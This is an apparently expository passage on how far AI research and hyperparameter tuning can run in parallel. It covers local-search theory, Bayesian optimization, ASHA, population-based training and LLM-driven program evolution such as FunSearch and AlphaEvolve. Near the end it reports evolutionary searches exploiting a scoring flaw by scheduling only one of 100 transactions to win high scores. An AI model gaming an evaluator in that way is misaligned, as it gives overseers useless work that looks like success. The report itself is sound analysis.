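In local search, parallel tests can replace rounds, but the searcher needs more tests in total. Suppose that a model has d settings with n possible values each, and that the team wants a combination that no single small change to one setting would improve. Brânzei and Li (2021), in *The Query Complexity of Local Search and Brouwer in Rounds*, prove that with a constant number of rounds k, and at least two settings, the number of tests needed grows as

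$$n^{\frac{d^{k+1}-d^{k}}{d^{k}-1}}$$

A team that chooses each test after seeing the previous results needs about n^(d/2) tests when d is at least 3. The table shows three settings with 1,000 values each. The row for 1,000 rounds uses Brânzei and Li's best method, which they have not shown to be optimal for three settings.

| Rounds | Growth of the number of tests | Tests for n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
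| 1 | n³ | 1,000,000,000 |
| 2 | n^2.25 | 5,600,000 |
| 3 | n^2.08 | 1,700,000 |
| About log n | n² | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | n^1.67 | 100,000 |
| About 32,000 | n^1.5 | 32,000 |

With two rounds, the team divides the grid into blocks and tests every point on their boundaries. It then tests every point in the block that contains the best boundary point. That block must contain a solution, because a path that starts at the best boundary point and improves at every step can never cross a boundary again. With more rounds, the team subdivides the chosen block before testing all of it.

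These results also imply a value for the parallelization exponent λ. When the number of rounds is n^α, with α between 0 and d/2, the number of tests grows as

$$n^{(d-1)-\frac{d-2}{d}\alpha}$$

Suppose that the team can run P tests at once and chooses the number of rounds that just keeps its hardware busy. Setting the tests per round equal to P gives a search time that falls in proportion to

$$P^{\frac{d}{2(d-1)}}$$

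so λ is 0.75 for three settings and 0.625 for five, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of settings grows. Fifty times the hardware makes the search about 19 times as fast with three settings and about 7 times as fast with very many. Modelers of AI research choose values in much the same range, though that may be a coincidence, since nobody has shown that AI research behaves like local search on a grid. The exponent also stops applying once the number of rounds has fallen to about log n.

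### The best of many independent attempts

Best-of-k needs only one round, because no attempt depends on another. If the scores of N attempts follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best score is about

$$\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

To derive this, let X₁ to X_N be the scores measured from the mean, and let M be the largest. For any positive t, e^(tM) is one of the N terms e^(tXᵢ), so it can't exceed their sum. Each term has expected value e^(t²σ²/2). The exponential function curves upward, so e raised to the expected value of tM is at most the expected value of e^(tM). Therefore

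$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\le N e^{t^2\sigma^2/2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}[M]\le\frac{\ln N}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right side is smallest when t = √(2 ln N)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln N).

The formula is therefore an upper bound, and it is well above the true value when N is small. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the exact value as an integral. In the table below, the gains for 10 and 100 attempts come from *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. The gains for the two larger numbers of attempts come from a close approximation in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* by Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024).

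| Attempts | Expected gain over the mean | Gain by the formula √(2 ln N) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54σ | 2.15σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 3.03σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 3.72σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87σ | 5.26σ |

In a single round, going from 1,000 attempts to a million adds only about as much to the expected best result as the first ten attempts. If each round instead starts from the best result of the previous one, and new attempts spread just as widely around it, a thousand attempts in ten rounds of 100 gain 25σ, compared with 3.24σ in a single round. This exaggerates the advantage of building on earlier results, because real improvements get harder to find. The one-round formula is also optimistic, because it assumes that attempts are independent, while copies of one model often make the same attempts. Experiments on AI agents can test how well the one-round formula holds.

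### The price of waiting

In the 1950s, economists at the RAND Corporation studied a similar choice for the US Air Force, which had to decide how many competing designs to fund. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, concluded that parallel development makes most sense when the Air Force wants a large advance, does not know which design will work best, and can build prototypes cheaply compared with the whole system.

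Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, retells an example from Nelson's 1961 paper. A prototype fighter aircraft costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build. The design has a 0.4 probability of being good. Finishing a good design takes another $50 million and 20 months, while finishing a poor one takes another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can build several prototypes at once and then finish a good one if there is one. Scherer adds a strategy that Nelson left out, building one prototype at a time and starting again if the design is poor.

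| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected months | Total if each month costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 | $148.0 million |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 | $137.3 million |
| Four at once | $96.5 million | 43.9 | $140.4 million |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 | $146.1 million |

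Building two prototypes at once is cheaper and faster than building one, because it makes an expensive second stage less likely. Building more than two at once costs the Air Force more but saves time. Building three at once is the cheapest of the five plans if a month's delay costs $1 million, but building them one after another is cheapest if a month's delay costs less than about $500,000.

Scherer also finds that plans combining parallel and serial work are more profitable than purely parallel ones, but that extending them beyond two periods adds little. This resembles the result for clinical trials, where most of the gain came from the first few chances to change the plan.

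Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (2001), in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, derive the best size for each round when exactly one of N candidates is right and a test settles for certain whether a candidate is the right one. If a test costs c and each round of waiting costs w, the best plan divides the candidates into n − 1 rounds, where n is the whole-number part of

$$\frac{1}{2}+\sqrt{\frac{1}{4}+\frac{2cN}{w}}$$

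as long as this lies between 2 and N. For 100 equally likely candidates, with c at $1,000 and w at $10,000, n is 5. The team should test 40 candidates, then 30, then 20, then 10, stopping when it finds the right one. On average this takes two rounds and 65 tests and costs $85,000. Testing all 100 at once would cost $110,000, and testing them one by one would cost over $550,000 on average.

Cheaper tests favor larger rounds. Drug companies went from testing five or ten compounds at a time to hundreds or thousands when the cost of making and screening them fell sharply. Cheaper compute should likewise lead AI researchers to run more experiments in each round. Faster tests favor smaller rounds, so shorter training runs would move researchers back toward testing in sequence, which uses fewer experiments.

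The effect of noisy tests is less clear. The published abstract of Loch and colleagues' paper states that noise makes parallel testing less attractive, but their 1999 working paper argues that noise makes it more attractive, because a team that learns less from each test needs more rounds and so loses more to delay.

### Computations without a known shortcut

Computer scientists use two classes of problems to describe the limits of parallel computing. P contains the problems that one processor can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. NC contains the problems that polynomially many processors can solve much faster, in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the logarithm of that length. Every problem in NC is also in P. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* assumes, as is widely believed, that some problems in P are not in NC.

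The P-complete problems are the most likely to have no fast parallel method, since a fast parallel method for any one of them would give one for every problem in P. One P-complete problem involves Rule 110, which starts with a row of cells, each on or off. Eight simple rules determine each cell in the next row from the three nearest cells above it. There seems to be no general way to find the state of a cell a million rows down without computing the rows in between. Simulating many colliding particles is similarly hard, because an arrangement of colliding balls can work as a computer.

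This classification doesn't settle how far AI research can run in parallel. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* acknowledges that it concerns the hardest cases, and that a parallel method may solve most practical ones or give a good enough approximate answer. The classes are also too coarse to predict a research schedule. A method that cut a million steps to a thousand would not put a problem in NC, but it would save a laboratory almost all of its waiting time. A problem in NC may also need far more processors than anyone can build.

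Research also differs from computation because researchers don't start with all the information they need and have to run experiments to get it, for example to learn how a new architecture behaves at scale. The theorems about rounds fit research better because they concern how many times a searcher has to wait for new information. They would still hold if every problem in P turned out to be in NC.

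### Which kind of search AI research resembles

Different parts of AI research resemble different mathematical problems. Comparing known values of a training setting is close to the clinical-trial problem, so a few large rounds should be enough. Combining known techniques whose benefits overlap is close to the submodular problem. A team that can't think of its next experiment until it has understood a surprising result is more like the searcher looking for hidden directions, and extra experiments in each round do little to reduce the number of rounds.

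The theorems do not show how much of the work falls into each group. Their worst cases may also be misleading, because mathematicians choose those functions to be hard to search, and real models are not designed that way. Researchers can often make a reasonable guess about the next step from small experiments and past experience, while the searcher in these theorems has no such guess.

A laboratory could test how much the number of rounds matters by giving several teams the same research problem and the same number of experiments, then letting some teams look at their results after every experiment and others only a few times. Ning and colleagues' control run, which withheld the log of earlier trials, was a rough version of this test. The comparison is easier to make when tuning training settings, because the options are known in advance and it is practical to repeat the whole search many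 times.

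## Parallel and sequential tuning of training settings

Before training a model, a developer has to choose its hyperparameters, the settings that training does not adjust. They include the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights), the batch size and the number of layers. The surest way to judge a choice of settings is to run a trial, which means training a model with them. Researchers have often measured how much it helps to wait for the results of earlier trials before choosing the next settings to try.

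### Searching in a single round

In grid search, the developer lists a few values for each setting and tries every combination. Five values for each of six settings make 15,625 trials. In random search, the developer draws each trial's settings at random from chosen ranges. Neither method uses the result of one trial to choose another, so all the trials can run at once.

Random search usually makes better use of a fixed number of trials than grid search does, as Bergstra and Bengio showed in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2012). Suppose that only one of two settings matters, and that a twentieth of its range gives good results. A three-by-three grid has nine trials but tests only three values of the setting that matters. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) puts the grid's chance of finding a good value at about 15 percent.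 Nine random trials test nine different values, which raises the chance to 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37 percent.

Bergstra and Bengio used random search to tune neural networks that had earlier been tuned by grid search, and found models at least as good in a small fraction of the computing time. Only a few settings mattered on most data sets, but which ones mattered varied, so nobody could have designed the right grid in advance.

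The number of trials a random search needs depends on how rare good settings are. To have a 95 percent chance of trying at least one of the best 5 percent of all combinations, a developer needs 59 trials. The number rises to 598 for the best 0.5 percent and about 6,000 for the best 0.05 percent. With enough hardware, each of these searches can still run in one round.

Bergstra and Bengio also tried a harder case, a type of network with 32 settings that earlier researchers had tuned by combining grid search with judgment. Purely random search did equally well on four of seven data sets and better on one. But Bergstra and colleagues (2011), in *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, had called random search unreliable for these networks. Methods that chose each trial from earlier results did significantly better on the most difficult of the problems than any previous method.

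### Choosing each trial from earlier results

The standard method of this kind is Bayesian optimization. It starts with a few random trials and fits a statistical model, often a Gaussian process, to their results. The model gives a predicted score and an uncertainty for every untried combination of settings. The method then picks a combination that looks promising, trains a network with it, adds the result to the data and refits the statistical model. Fitting and picking usually take little time, but each new fit has to wait for the latest training run to finish.

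One common rule picks the combination x with the largest value of

$$\mu(x)+\sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(x)$$

where μ is the predicted score, σ the uncertainty and β a number that controls how much the search favors unexplored regions.

A simple way to measure the benefit of sequential tuning is to count how many extra random trials would do as well. In *Hyperband*, Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016) gave random search twice the budget of its competitors, as if it had a second machine. On three image-recognition tasks with eight settings, none of three standard Bayesian methods consistently beat this doubled random search. On 117 mostly small data sets, with 110 settings and an hour per search, it had the best average rank, though nearly every method was within half a percentage point of ordinary random search.

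Turner and colleagues describe a 2020 contest with a very different result in *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* (2021). Each entry tuned standard machine-learning models in 16 rounds of eight trials, 128 in all. Of the 65 teams, 61 beat random search. Random search would have needed 15,512 trials to match the winner, about 121 times as many as the winner used.

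If all trials take equally long, running those 15,512 at once takes a sixteenth of the time but 1,939 times the hardware. This corresponds to a parallelization exponent λ of about 0.37, slightly below the most pessimistic value Greenblatt had seen anyone propose for research as a whole. The exponent is an average over the range from 8 to 15,512 simultaneous trials, and a plan with a few large rounds would probably need much less hardware.

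The two comparisons conflict less than they seem to, because random search improves slowly as trials are added. If scores followed a normal distribution, going from 50 random trials to 100 would raise the expected best score by only a quarter of a standard deviation, and going from 128 to 15,512 would raise it by about 1.4. The contest winner's solid advantage in score was therefore equivalent to a very large advantage in trials. The standard methods in the Hyperband tests could not reliably gain even a quarter of a standard deviation. The tasks and methods also differed, so neither figure is a general measure of how much is lost by running trials in parallel instead of one after another.

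### Filling a batch before the results arrive

Bayesian optimization can also use several machines at once, but it then has to choose some trials before the results of others are available. Taking the ten highest-scoring combinations works badly because they tend to be similar, so testing all ten reveals little more than testing one.

*Parallelizing Exploration–Exploitation Tradeoffs with Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Desautels, Krause and Burdick, 2012) avoids this by using a property of Gaussian processes. The uncertainty σ depends only on which combinations the developer has tested, not on the results. The method picks the first trial of a batch, immediately reduces the uncertainty around it as if the result had arrived, and then picks the next. Combinations near a pending trial become less attractive, so the batch spreads out. The predicted scores don't change until the whole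 batch has finished.

The method acts on information it does not yet have, and has to widen its error margins to compensate. Desautels and colleagues prove that its total regret, the shortfall of all its trials from the best possible score, exceeds that of one-at-a-time choice by at most a constant factor, plus the cost of some initial trials chosen without feedback. The factor does not depend on the batch size, provided that batches stay small compared with the whole search. It can depend heavily on the number of settings d, though. For one standard class of smooth functions it is

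$$e^{(2d/e)^d}$$

or about 2 for one setting, 9 for two and 47,000 for three. A guarantee with a factor of 47,000 is useless in practice.

The experiments were far more encouraging. With batches of ten, the method trailed one-at-a-time choice only until the first batch came back. After that, the two did about equally well for the same number of trials, and the batch method needed a tenth as many rounds. One test used recordings from rats with spinal cord injuries to find the pair of electrodes that best activated a leg muscle. One-at-a-time choice settled on the best pair in 18 of 100 attempts, and the batch method in roughly 40. Choosing ten trials before seeing any of their results had forced the batch method to explore more widely, which helped because the data had several misleading peaks.

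*Parallel Gaussian Process Optimization with Upper Confidence Bound and Pure Exploration* (Contal, Buffoni and colleagues, 2013) analyzes the same trade-off with the number of rounds fixed. Running K trials in each round improves the guarantee on regret by a factor of about √K, so 25 machines make it about five times as good.

A batch also wastes time if its trials differ in length, because machines that finish early wait for the slowest trial. Kandasamy, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2017), in *Asynchronous Parallel Bayesian Optimisation via Thompson Sampling*, start a new trial whenever a machine becomes free. In Thompson sampling, the search draws one random function from all those that fit the results so far, and tests the combination of settings where that function is highest. Different machines get different random functions, so they rarely repeat each other's trials, and the method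 needs no separate step to spread them out.

With M machines, each choice lacks the results of the M − 1 trials still running. For an equal number of trials, choosing one at a time therefore works best, running full batches is slightly worse, and starting a new trial whenever a machine is free is worst. For an equal amount of time the order reverses, because M machines that never wait finish M times as many trials as one. If trial times vary a lot (following an exponential distribution), waiting for full batches cuts the number of trials finished in that time by a factor of about log M.

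Kandasamy and colleagues checked this by tuning an image-recognition network on four GPUs for two hours. Each run took about 4 to 16 minutes. The figures below come from nine repetitions.

| Method | Trials finished in two hours | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling, no waiting | 80 to 88 | About 80% |
| Thompson sampling, batches of four | 56 to 68 | 77.2% |
| Random search, no waiting | 93 to 105 | 76.1% |

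Random search finished the most trials but ranked last of the three methods. Learning from earlier results improved the outcome by about four percentage points here, but only when machines did not sit idle waiting for those results.

These results all concern searches with many more trials than machines. With 500 machines and time for only one training run on each, Bayesian optimization has no results to learn from when it chooses the 500 settings, so its choices are little better than random.

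### Deciding while the runs are still going

A network that is going to fail often looks bad early, so successive halving uses early results to decide which runs to continue. It trains many combinations of settings briefly, keeps the best fraction, trains those for longer, and repeats. Fully training nine combinations that take nine days each would use 81 machine-days. Successive halving trains all nine for one day, the best three for three days and the best one for nine, which uses 27 machine-days even if every stage starts from scratch. On nine machines, with each stage resuming from a checkpoint, the search takes nine days, the same as one full run, so the two rounds of selection add no time.

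Hyperband repeats successive halving with more and less drastic cuts, in case early results are misleading. On the three image tasks, only Hyperband and a method combining Bayesian optimization with early stopping consistently beat random search given twice the budget. Hyperband was more than 20 times as fast as ordinary random search on these tasks. Streeter (2019), in *Bayes Optimal Early Stopping Policies for Black-Box Optimization*, reached a target accuracy up to 13 times as fast as random search by calculating when to abandon each run. *BOHB* (2018) notes that Hyperband's lead over random search usually narrows with a large budget, because Hyperband still draws its combinations at random.

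Slow trials hold up successive halving, as they do batches, because no combination can advance until its whole stage has finished. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) describes how this leaves machines idle. *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018) removed the wait with asynchronous successive halving, or ASHA. Whenever a machine becomes free, ASHA looks for a combination that ranks in, say, the top quarter of those that have finished its stage so far, and trains it further. If there is none, it starts a new random combination. ASHA advances some combinations that would not have made the cut once all the results were in, but the number of these mistakes grows only as about the square root of the number of trials, so there would be around 30 among 1,000 trials.

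Li and colleagues timed ASHA on two searches for image-recognition networks, first with one machine and then with 25.

| Search | Time with 1 machine | Time with 25 machines | Speedup | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Nearly 400 minutes | Just over 40 minutes | About 10 | 0.7 |
| Harder | About 700 minutes | Under 25 minutes | About 28 | 1.0 |

The harder search had enough bad combinations to give every machine useful work. In the easier search, a single machine found a good combination after trying only a few hundred. With 25 machines, that search took about as long as training one network, so adding more machines could save little time. Li and colleagues also ran ASHA on 500 machines to tune an older type of language model, and it again found good settings in about the time of one full training run.

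In the one-machine tests, ASHA did about as well as the method in *BOHB*, which uses the same early stopping but picks combinations of settings by Bayesian optimization. So on these tasks, most of the benefit of using results came from stopping bad runs rather than from choosing better combinations to try.

Once a search takes about as long as a single run, the only way to shorten it is to shorten the run. Li and colleagues consider a cluster of 128 older GPUs and a network that takes 24 days to train on one of them. With one GPU per network, the cluster trains 5.3 networks a day, but the first results take 24 days. With 16 GPUs per network, the most it can use before efficiency drops below 75 percent, the cluster trains about four networks a day, and each takes two days. Throughput falls by a quarter, but results arrive in a twelfth of the time, which would usually be worthwhile for a search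 that has to wait for them.

### Changing the settings during the run

Population-based training changes the settings of runs already in progress. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017), Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues start a population of networks with random settings and compare them at regular intervals. In one version, a network in the bottom fifth copies the weights and settings of one in the top fifth, multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2 at random, and continues training.

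The method takes no longer than one training run but allows many decisions along the way. In a translation experiment, 32 networks each trained for 400,000 steps and could copy a better network every 2,000 steps, which gave each about 200 chances to react to results. A search that waited for a full run before each decision would have taken about 200 times as long.

Jaderberg and colleagues compared it with random search on equal numbers of machines for three groups of games. Scores are percentages of human performance.

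| Games | Machines | Random search | Population-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab | 40 | 93% | 106% |
| Atari | 80 | 147% | 181% |
| StarCraft II tasks | 30 | 36% | 39% |

Both methods trained for the same number of steps, so these gains took no extra time. Part of the gain comes from raising or lowering settings during training, as population-based training can. Random search keeps each setting fixed, so it could not have found these changing settings with any number of trials. When Jaderberg and colleagues used the final settings from population-based training for a whole run, the result was worse.

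Population-based training benefits less and less from extra machines. Populations of ten or fewer gave erratic results, 20 to 40 were enough for consistent gains, and larger ones added little for the extra compute. The method is also greedy, so it can discard a network that starts slowly but would have performed best in the end. A network can copy another's weights only if the two have the same structure, so the standard method cannot compare different architectures.

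### Starting from better guesses

A developer who knows roughly where the good settings lie needs fewer trials and no extra rounds. If prior knowledge narrows the ranges so that 5 percent of combinations are good rather than 0.5 percent, random search needs 59 trials instead of 598. According to the Hyperband paper, Bayesian methods did about as well as random search in the search with 110 settings, but starting them from settings that had worked on similar data sets helped.

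Language models may supply this kind of knowledge, since they were trained on a lot of text about which settings usually work. They also seem to do better when they can see results. Ning and colleagues' control run suggested this, though the agents in that run could rewrite the training program as well as adjust its settings.

Developers can also tune a small model and carry the settings over to a large one. The formula for the critical batch size is one rule for doing this. Another method, maximal update parametrization, rescales the initial weights and learning rates as a model gets wider, so that the best learning rate stays roughly the same. These rules save time as well as compute, because thirty rounds of tuning on a small model with a thousandth of the compute take about as many sequential steps as one full run.

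Carrying settings over fails when the best value depends on the size of the run in a way nobody has worked out. Early stopping has the same weakness. In the Hyperband paper, Li and colleagues give the example of decision trees, which should grow deeper when there is more data, so a short trial on a small sample favors trees that are too shallow. They recommend rewriting such settings so that they do not depend on the amount of data, and did this for one of their own settings by dividing it by the size of the training set.

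### Why research is harder to run in parallel than tuning

Tuning suits parallel search unusually well because usually only a few settings matter, every trial produces a number that developers can compare, and the search ranges include good answers from the start. A team could have matched the contest's winner by running 15,512 random trials at the same time, but only because the organizers had fixed the space of options beforehand.

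Much research adds to that space. The search with 110 settings could choose among 15 kinds of classifier, but somebody had to invent each of them first. Random draws from a list of learning rates and layer counts will not produce a new training algorithm or lead anyone to suspect a fault in the attention code. The speedups from ASHA and population-based training therefore probably overstate how much time extra machines can save in research as a whole. They are better evidence about getting a known method to work, which a laboratory with enough hardware can often do in little more than the time of one training run.

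## Automated search for architectures and algorithms

Tuning picks values for settings that somebody has already listed. Neural architecture search also picks the structure of the network, such as what each layer computes and how the layers connect. Newer systems search over whole computer programs and can produce designs that nobody had thought of, so they resemble research more closely than tuning does.

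### Generations and populations

In nearly all of these searches, a program repeatedly proposes candidates, runs and scores each one, and uses the scores to propose more. In evolutionary search, the program picks good candidates as parents and changes them slightly to make children.

Each pass through the loop is a generation. Candidates in the same generation can run at the same time, but no child can exist before its parent has a score. The number of generations is therefore the search's serial depth, and the population, the number of candidates in each generation, is its width. A search with T generations of N candidates makes

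$$C = T \times N$$

evaluations. With enough machines, it takes T times as long as one evaluation. If an evaluation takes ten minutes, 512 of them take ten minutes as a single generation and three and a half days as a chain in which each builds on the last. Many systems start a new candidate whenever a machine is free instead of waiting for a whole generation. Their serial depth is then the longest line of descent.

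### Architecture search before language models

Early architecture searches ran very many experiments in parallel and fairly few in sequence. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2017) trained a neural network to write descriptions of other networks, rewarding it when a description led to an accurate image classifier. They trained 12,800 classifiers on 800 GPUs, one at a time on each GPU, so each GPU trained about 16 in a row, which is roughly the serial depth of the search.

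*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real et al., 2019) compared evolution, reinforcement learning and random search on the same set of possible architectures. Evolution improved fastest at first. Evolution and reinforcement learning, which both use earlier results to choose what to try next, ended at similar accuracy, and both did better than random search, which doesn't use earlier results.

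In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Li and Talwalkar let all candidates share one set of trained weights, so scoring a candidate did not require a separate training run. Random search with shared weights was competitive with the leading methods of the time and needed hardly any serial depth beyond training those weights.

Parallel experiments could replace sequential ones here largely because people had designed the search space well. They had drawn on years of earlier image recognition research to choose the building blocks and the ways to connect them, and many random combinations were good. The length of the search does not include the time spent on that earlier research.

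### Language models as the source of new candidates

Ordinary evolutionary search changes programs at random, and most of the changes break them. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes the changes. FunSearch prompts the model with two earlier programs, ordered by score, to write a better version. An evaluator runs the new program, and if it works, FunSearch stores it with its score for possible use in later prompts.

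FunSearch divides its programs into islands that evolve separately. Every four hours it clears the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a good program from a surviving island. In effect, it runs several searches in parallel and moves effort away from those that are doing worse.

One test was the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in which no three lie on a line, on a grid with three positions along each axis. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, larger than any known before. The experiments used around a million samples from the language model, typically with 15 machines writing programs and 150 processors scoring them. Only 4 of 140 runs found the record set. At that rate, a team would need 104 runs for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one such set, but it could do all the runs in parallel.

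In a related result, a first search raised a lower bound on how fast cap sets grow with dimension from 2.2180 to 2.2184. Romera-Paredes and colleagues then read the winning program, noticed that it treated the coordinates symmetrically, and restricted the next search to symmetric solutions. That search reached 2.2202, a gain more than four times as large. Extra runs could not have replaced this step, because the second search could not start until the first had finished and somebody had understood its result.

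AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, uses stronger language models and can edit programs of hundreds of lines, while FunSearch changed a single function of 10 to 20 lines. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system needs thousands of samples, while FunSearch needed millions. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer in about 75 percent of cases and beat it in about 20 percent. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in 56 years.

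AlphaEvolve has also modestly sped up AI development. According to Google Cloud, it made one important piece of code for Gemini, Google's language model, 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent.

Later systems differ greatly in how much they search. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2026) reports about 150 language-model calls in a run of ShinkaEvolve and 204,800 candidates in a run of ThetaEvolve. More rounds can sometimes make up for a weaker model. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system of this kind. Using it, three language models beat AlphaEvolve's reported score on a geometry problem within the standard budget, while a fourth, smaller model needed 50 extra rounds to do so.

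### Searching without parents

If good programs have to descend from other good programs, a search needs many generations. One way to test this is to start every attempt from the initial program instead of from earlier successes. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) reports such a test on circle packing, where the program has to fit a fixed number of circles into a square and maximize the sum of their radii. The version that always started from the initial program, without feedback, improved the least. Always starting from the best program so far worked well early and then stalled. Choosing among several good parents worked best.

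Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, got a different answer. They gave ShinkaEvolve and two simpler methods $20 each on nine mathematical problems. One method sampled programs independently and kept the best. The other generated a batch, showed the language model a random selection of the programs that had run successfully, regardless of their scores, and asked for another batch.

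Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the batch method did so on six. Both took one to three hours per problem, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten, because more of their work could run in parallel. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so luck may explain some of the differences. Still, on several of these problems, a search with little or no serial depth did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve.

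The two simple methods fell short on some tasks. One was to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. The simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402, while AlphaEvolve had reached 593, probably with a much larger budget and more expert guidance. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that problems like this one favor building on earlier answers. Independent sampling matched or beat a specialized system called AIDE on only two of ten machine-learning competitions, and the batch method did so on six. *AIRA_2* also compares evolution with independent attempts in this setting.

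The choice of search space often mattered more than the search method. On the uncertainty inequality problem, where lower is better, all the methods improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then restated the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, and all three methods they tested reached 0.3482. This improvement was about twenty times as large as the one from the original search. Hints from experts had a similar effect on circle packing. ShinkaEvolve found a known good answer in all three runs with hints, but in only one of three runs without them.

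### More generations or more candidates

Xing and colleagues directly measured the trade-off between width and depth. They gave small language models up to 512 calls on three geometry problems and tried every power-of-two split between the number of generations and the number of candidates per generation. Each new generation started from the best program so far. With 128 calls, the best split scored up to 0.12 higher than a single generation, on a scale where 1 is the best published result.

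If V is a search's score, its remaining gap to the best published result is 1 − V. Their fit to this gap can be written as

$$1-V=K\,T^{a}\,N^{\,b+c\ln T}$$

where K, a, b and c are fitted constants. More generations help when a + c ln N is negative, and more candidates help when b + c ln T is negative. The fit also implies how many generations a wider search can save while reaching the same score. Holding V constant gives a parallelization exponent of

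$$\lambda=\frac{b+c\ln T}{a+c\ln N}$$

The table shows its value for a search of 16 generations with 16 candidates each. The models are the 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, an open-weight language model.

| Problem | Model size | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles in a square | 8 billion | 0.84 |
| Packing 26 circles in a square | 14 billion | 0.84 |
| Spacing 16 points evenly | 8 billion | 1.16 |
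| Spacing 16 points evenly | 14 billion | 0.79 |
| Placing 11 points so that no three form a small triangle | 8 billion | 0.51 |

Doubling the candidates in each generation therefore cuts the number of generations needed by 30 to 55 percent. Most of these values are higher than the 0.4 to 0.7 that growth modelers tend to use for research as a whole. A value above 1 is possible because a narrow search can spend its entire budget refining a poor approach. Xing and colleagues think that the language model seldom proposes the right approach to some problems, so a wider generation is more likely to include it. These values come from searches of at most 512 calls and are weak evidence of what happens with thousands of candidates per generation.

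The best way to divide a budget between the number of searches and the steps in each depends on the system and the problem. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary systems on five problems, with 40 independent searches of 200 steps each. With a tenth of that budget on one scheduling problem, EvoX did best with 4 searches of 196 steps, and OpenEvolve with 36 searches of 22 steps. On a different problem, a third system stopped improving after 40 steps. Nobody yet knows how to predict the best division without trying many of them.

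Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*. They used more than 3.1 million samples to test 30 search procedures on 12 combinations of a language model and a mathematical problem. None was reliably better than repeatedly changing the best program so far, and moving the budget from candidates to generations gave no consistent gain.

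Stopping weak searches early helped more. With the compute needed for five full searches, Gupta and colleagues could start 12 different ones and cut them to five, then two, then one as results came in. The average score was 85.75 percent, up from 84.35 percent for five full runs of the simple method. As in successive halving, the surviving search still has to run to the end.

Wider searches are also more likely to exploit a flaw in the scoring. Oved and colleagues used a database scheduling task whose evaluator did not check that a program had scheduled all 100 transactions. In 2 of its 40 searches, one system found programs that scheduled a single transaction and skipped the other 99. These programs scored more than four times as high as any earlier result. A single search would probably have missed the flaw, but a team that ran all 40 and kept the best score would have chosen a useless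 program.

### One agent or four

In most of these systems, a fixed rule determines which earlier programs the language model sees. AgentDiscover leaves that choice to a coding agent, a language model that can write and run code with tools. The agent looks up earlier attempts in a database, runs its own experiments and submits candidates for scoring. One test was to make a program run in as few processor cycles as possible. Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentDiscover* that the agent reached 1,016 cycles for $25 of model use, while the best of four other systems reached 1,098 for $118.

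Farahbakhsh and colleagues also ran the transaction-scheduling task five times with one agent and five times with four agents that shared a database. The four agents reached good solutions sooner because they could test up to four times as many candidates in the same time. At equal spending, there was no clear difference between the two setups.

If that holds up, a candidate from one of four parallel agents was about as useful as a candidate from a single agent working alone, and λ is close to 1 for one to four agents. The agents could read one another's results as soon as the scores arrived, so they lost little information by working in parallel. But five runs are too few to rule out a moderate loss, and a company could have thousands of agents instead of four.

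Agents can also share results less often. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several workers each run their own series of research cycles and share their conclusions only between cycles. Lange and colleagues built it partly because research agents tend to make small, safe improvements to whatever already works.

### One experiment at a time

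*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) shows this tendency in a single research agent. Over about ten weeks, the agent tested roughly a hundred ideas for improving an unusual type of image-recognition network. Safdar and Saadeldin never let it run two experiments at once, because they thought parallel runs would make it harder to tell which change had caused each result and to diagnose failures.

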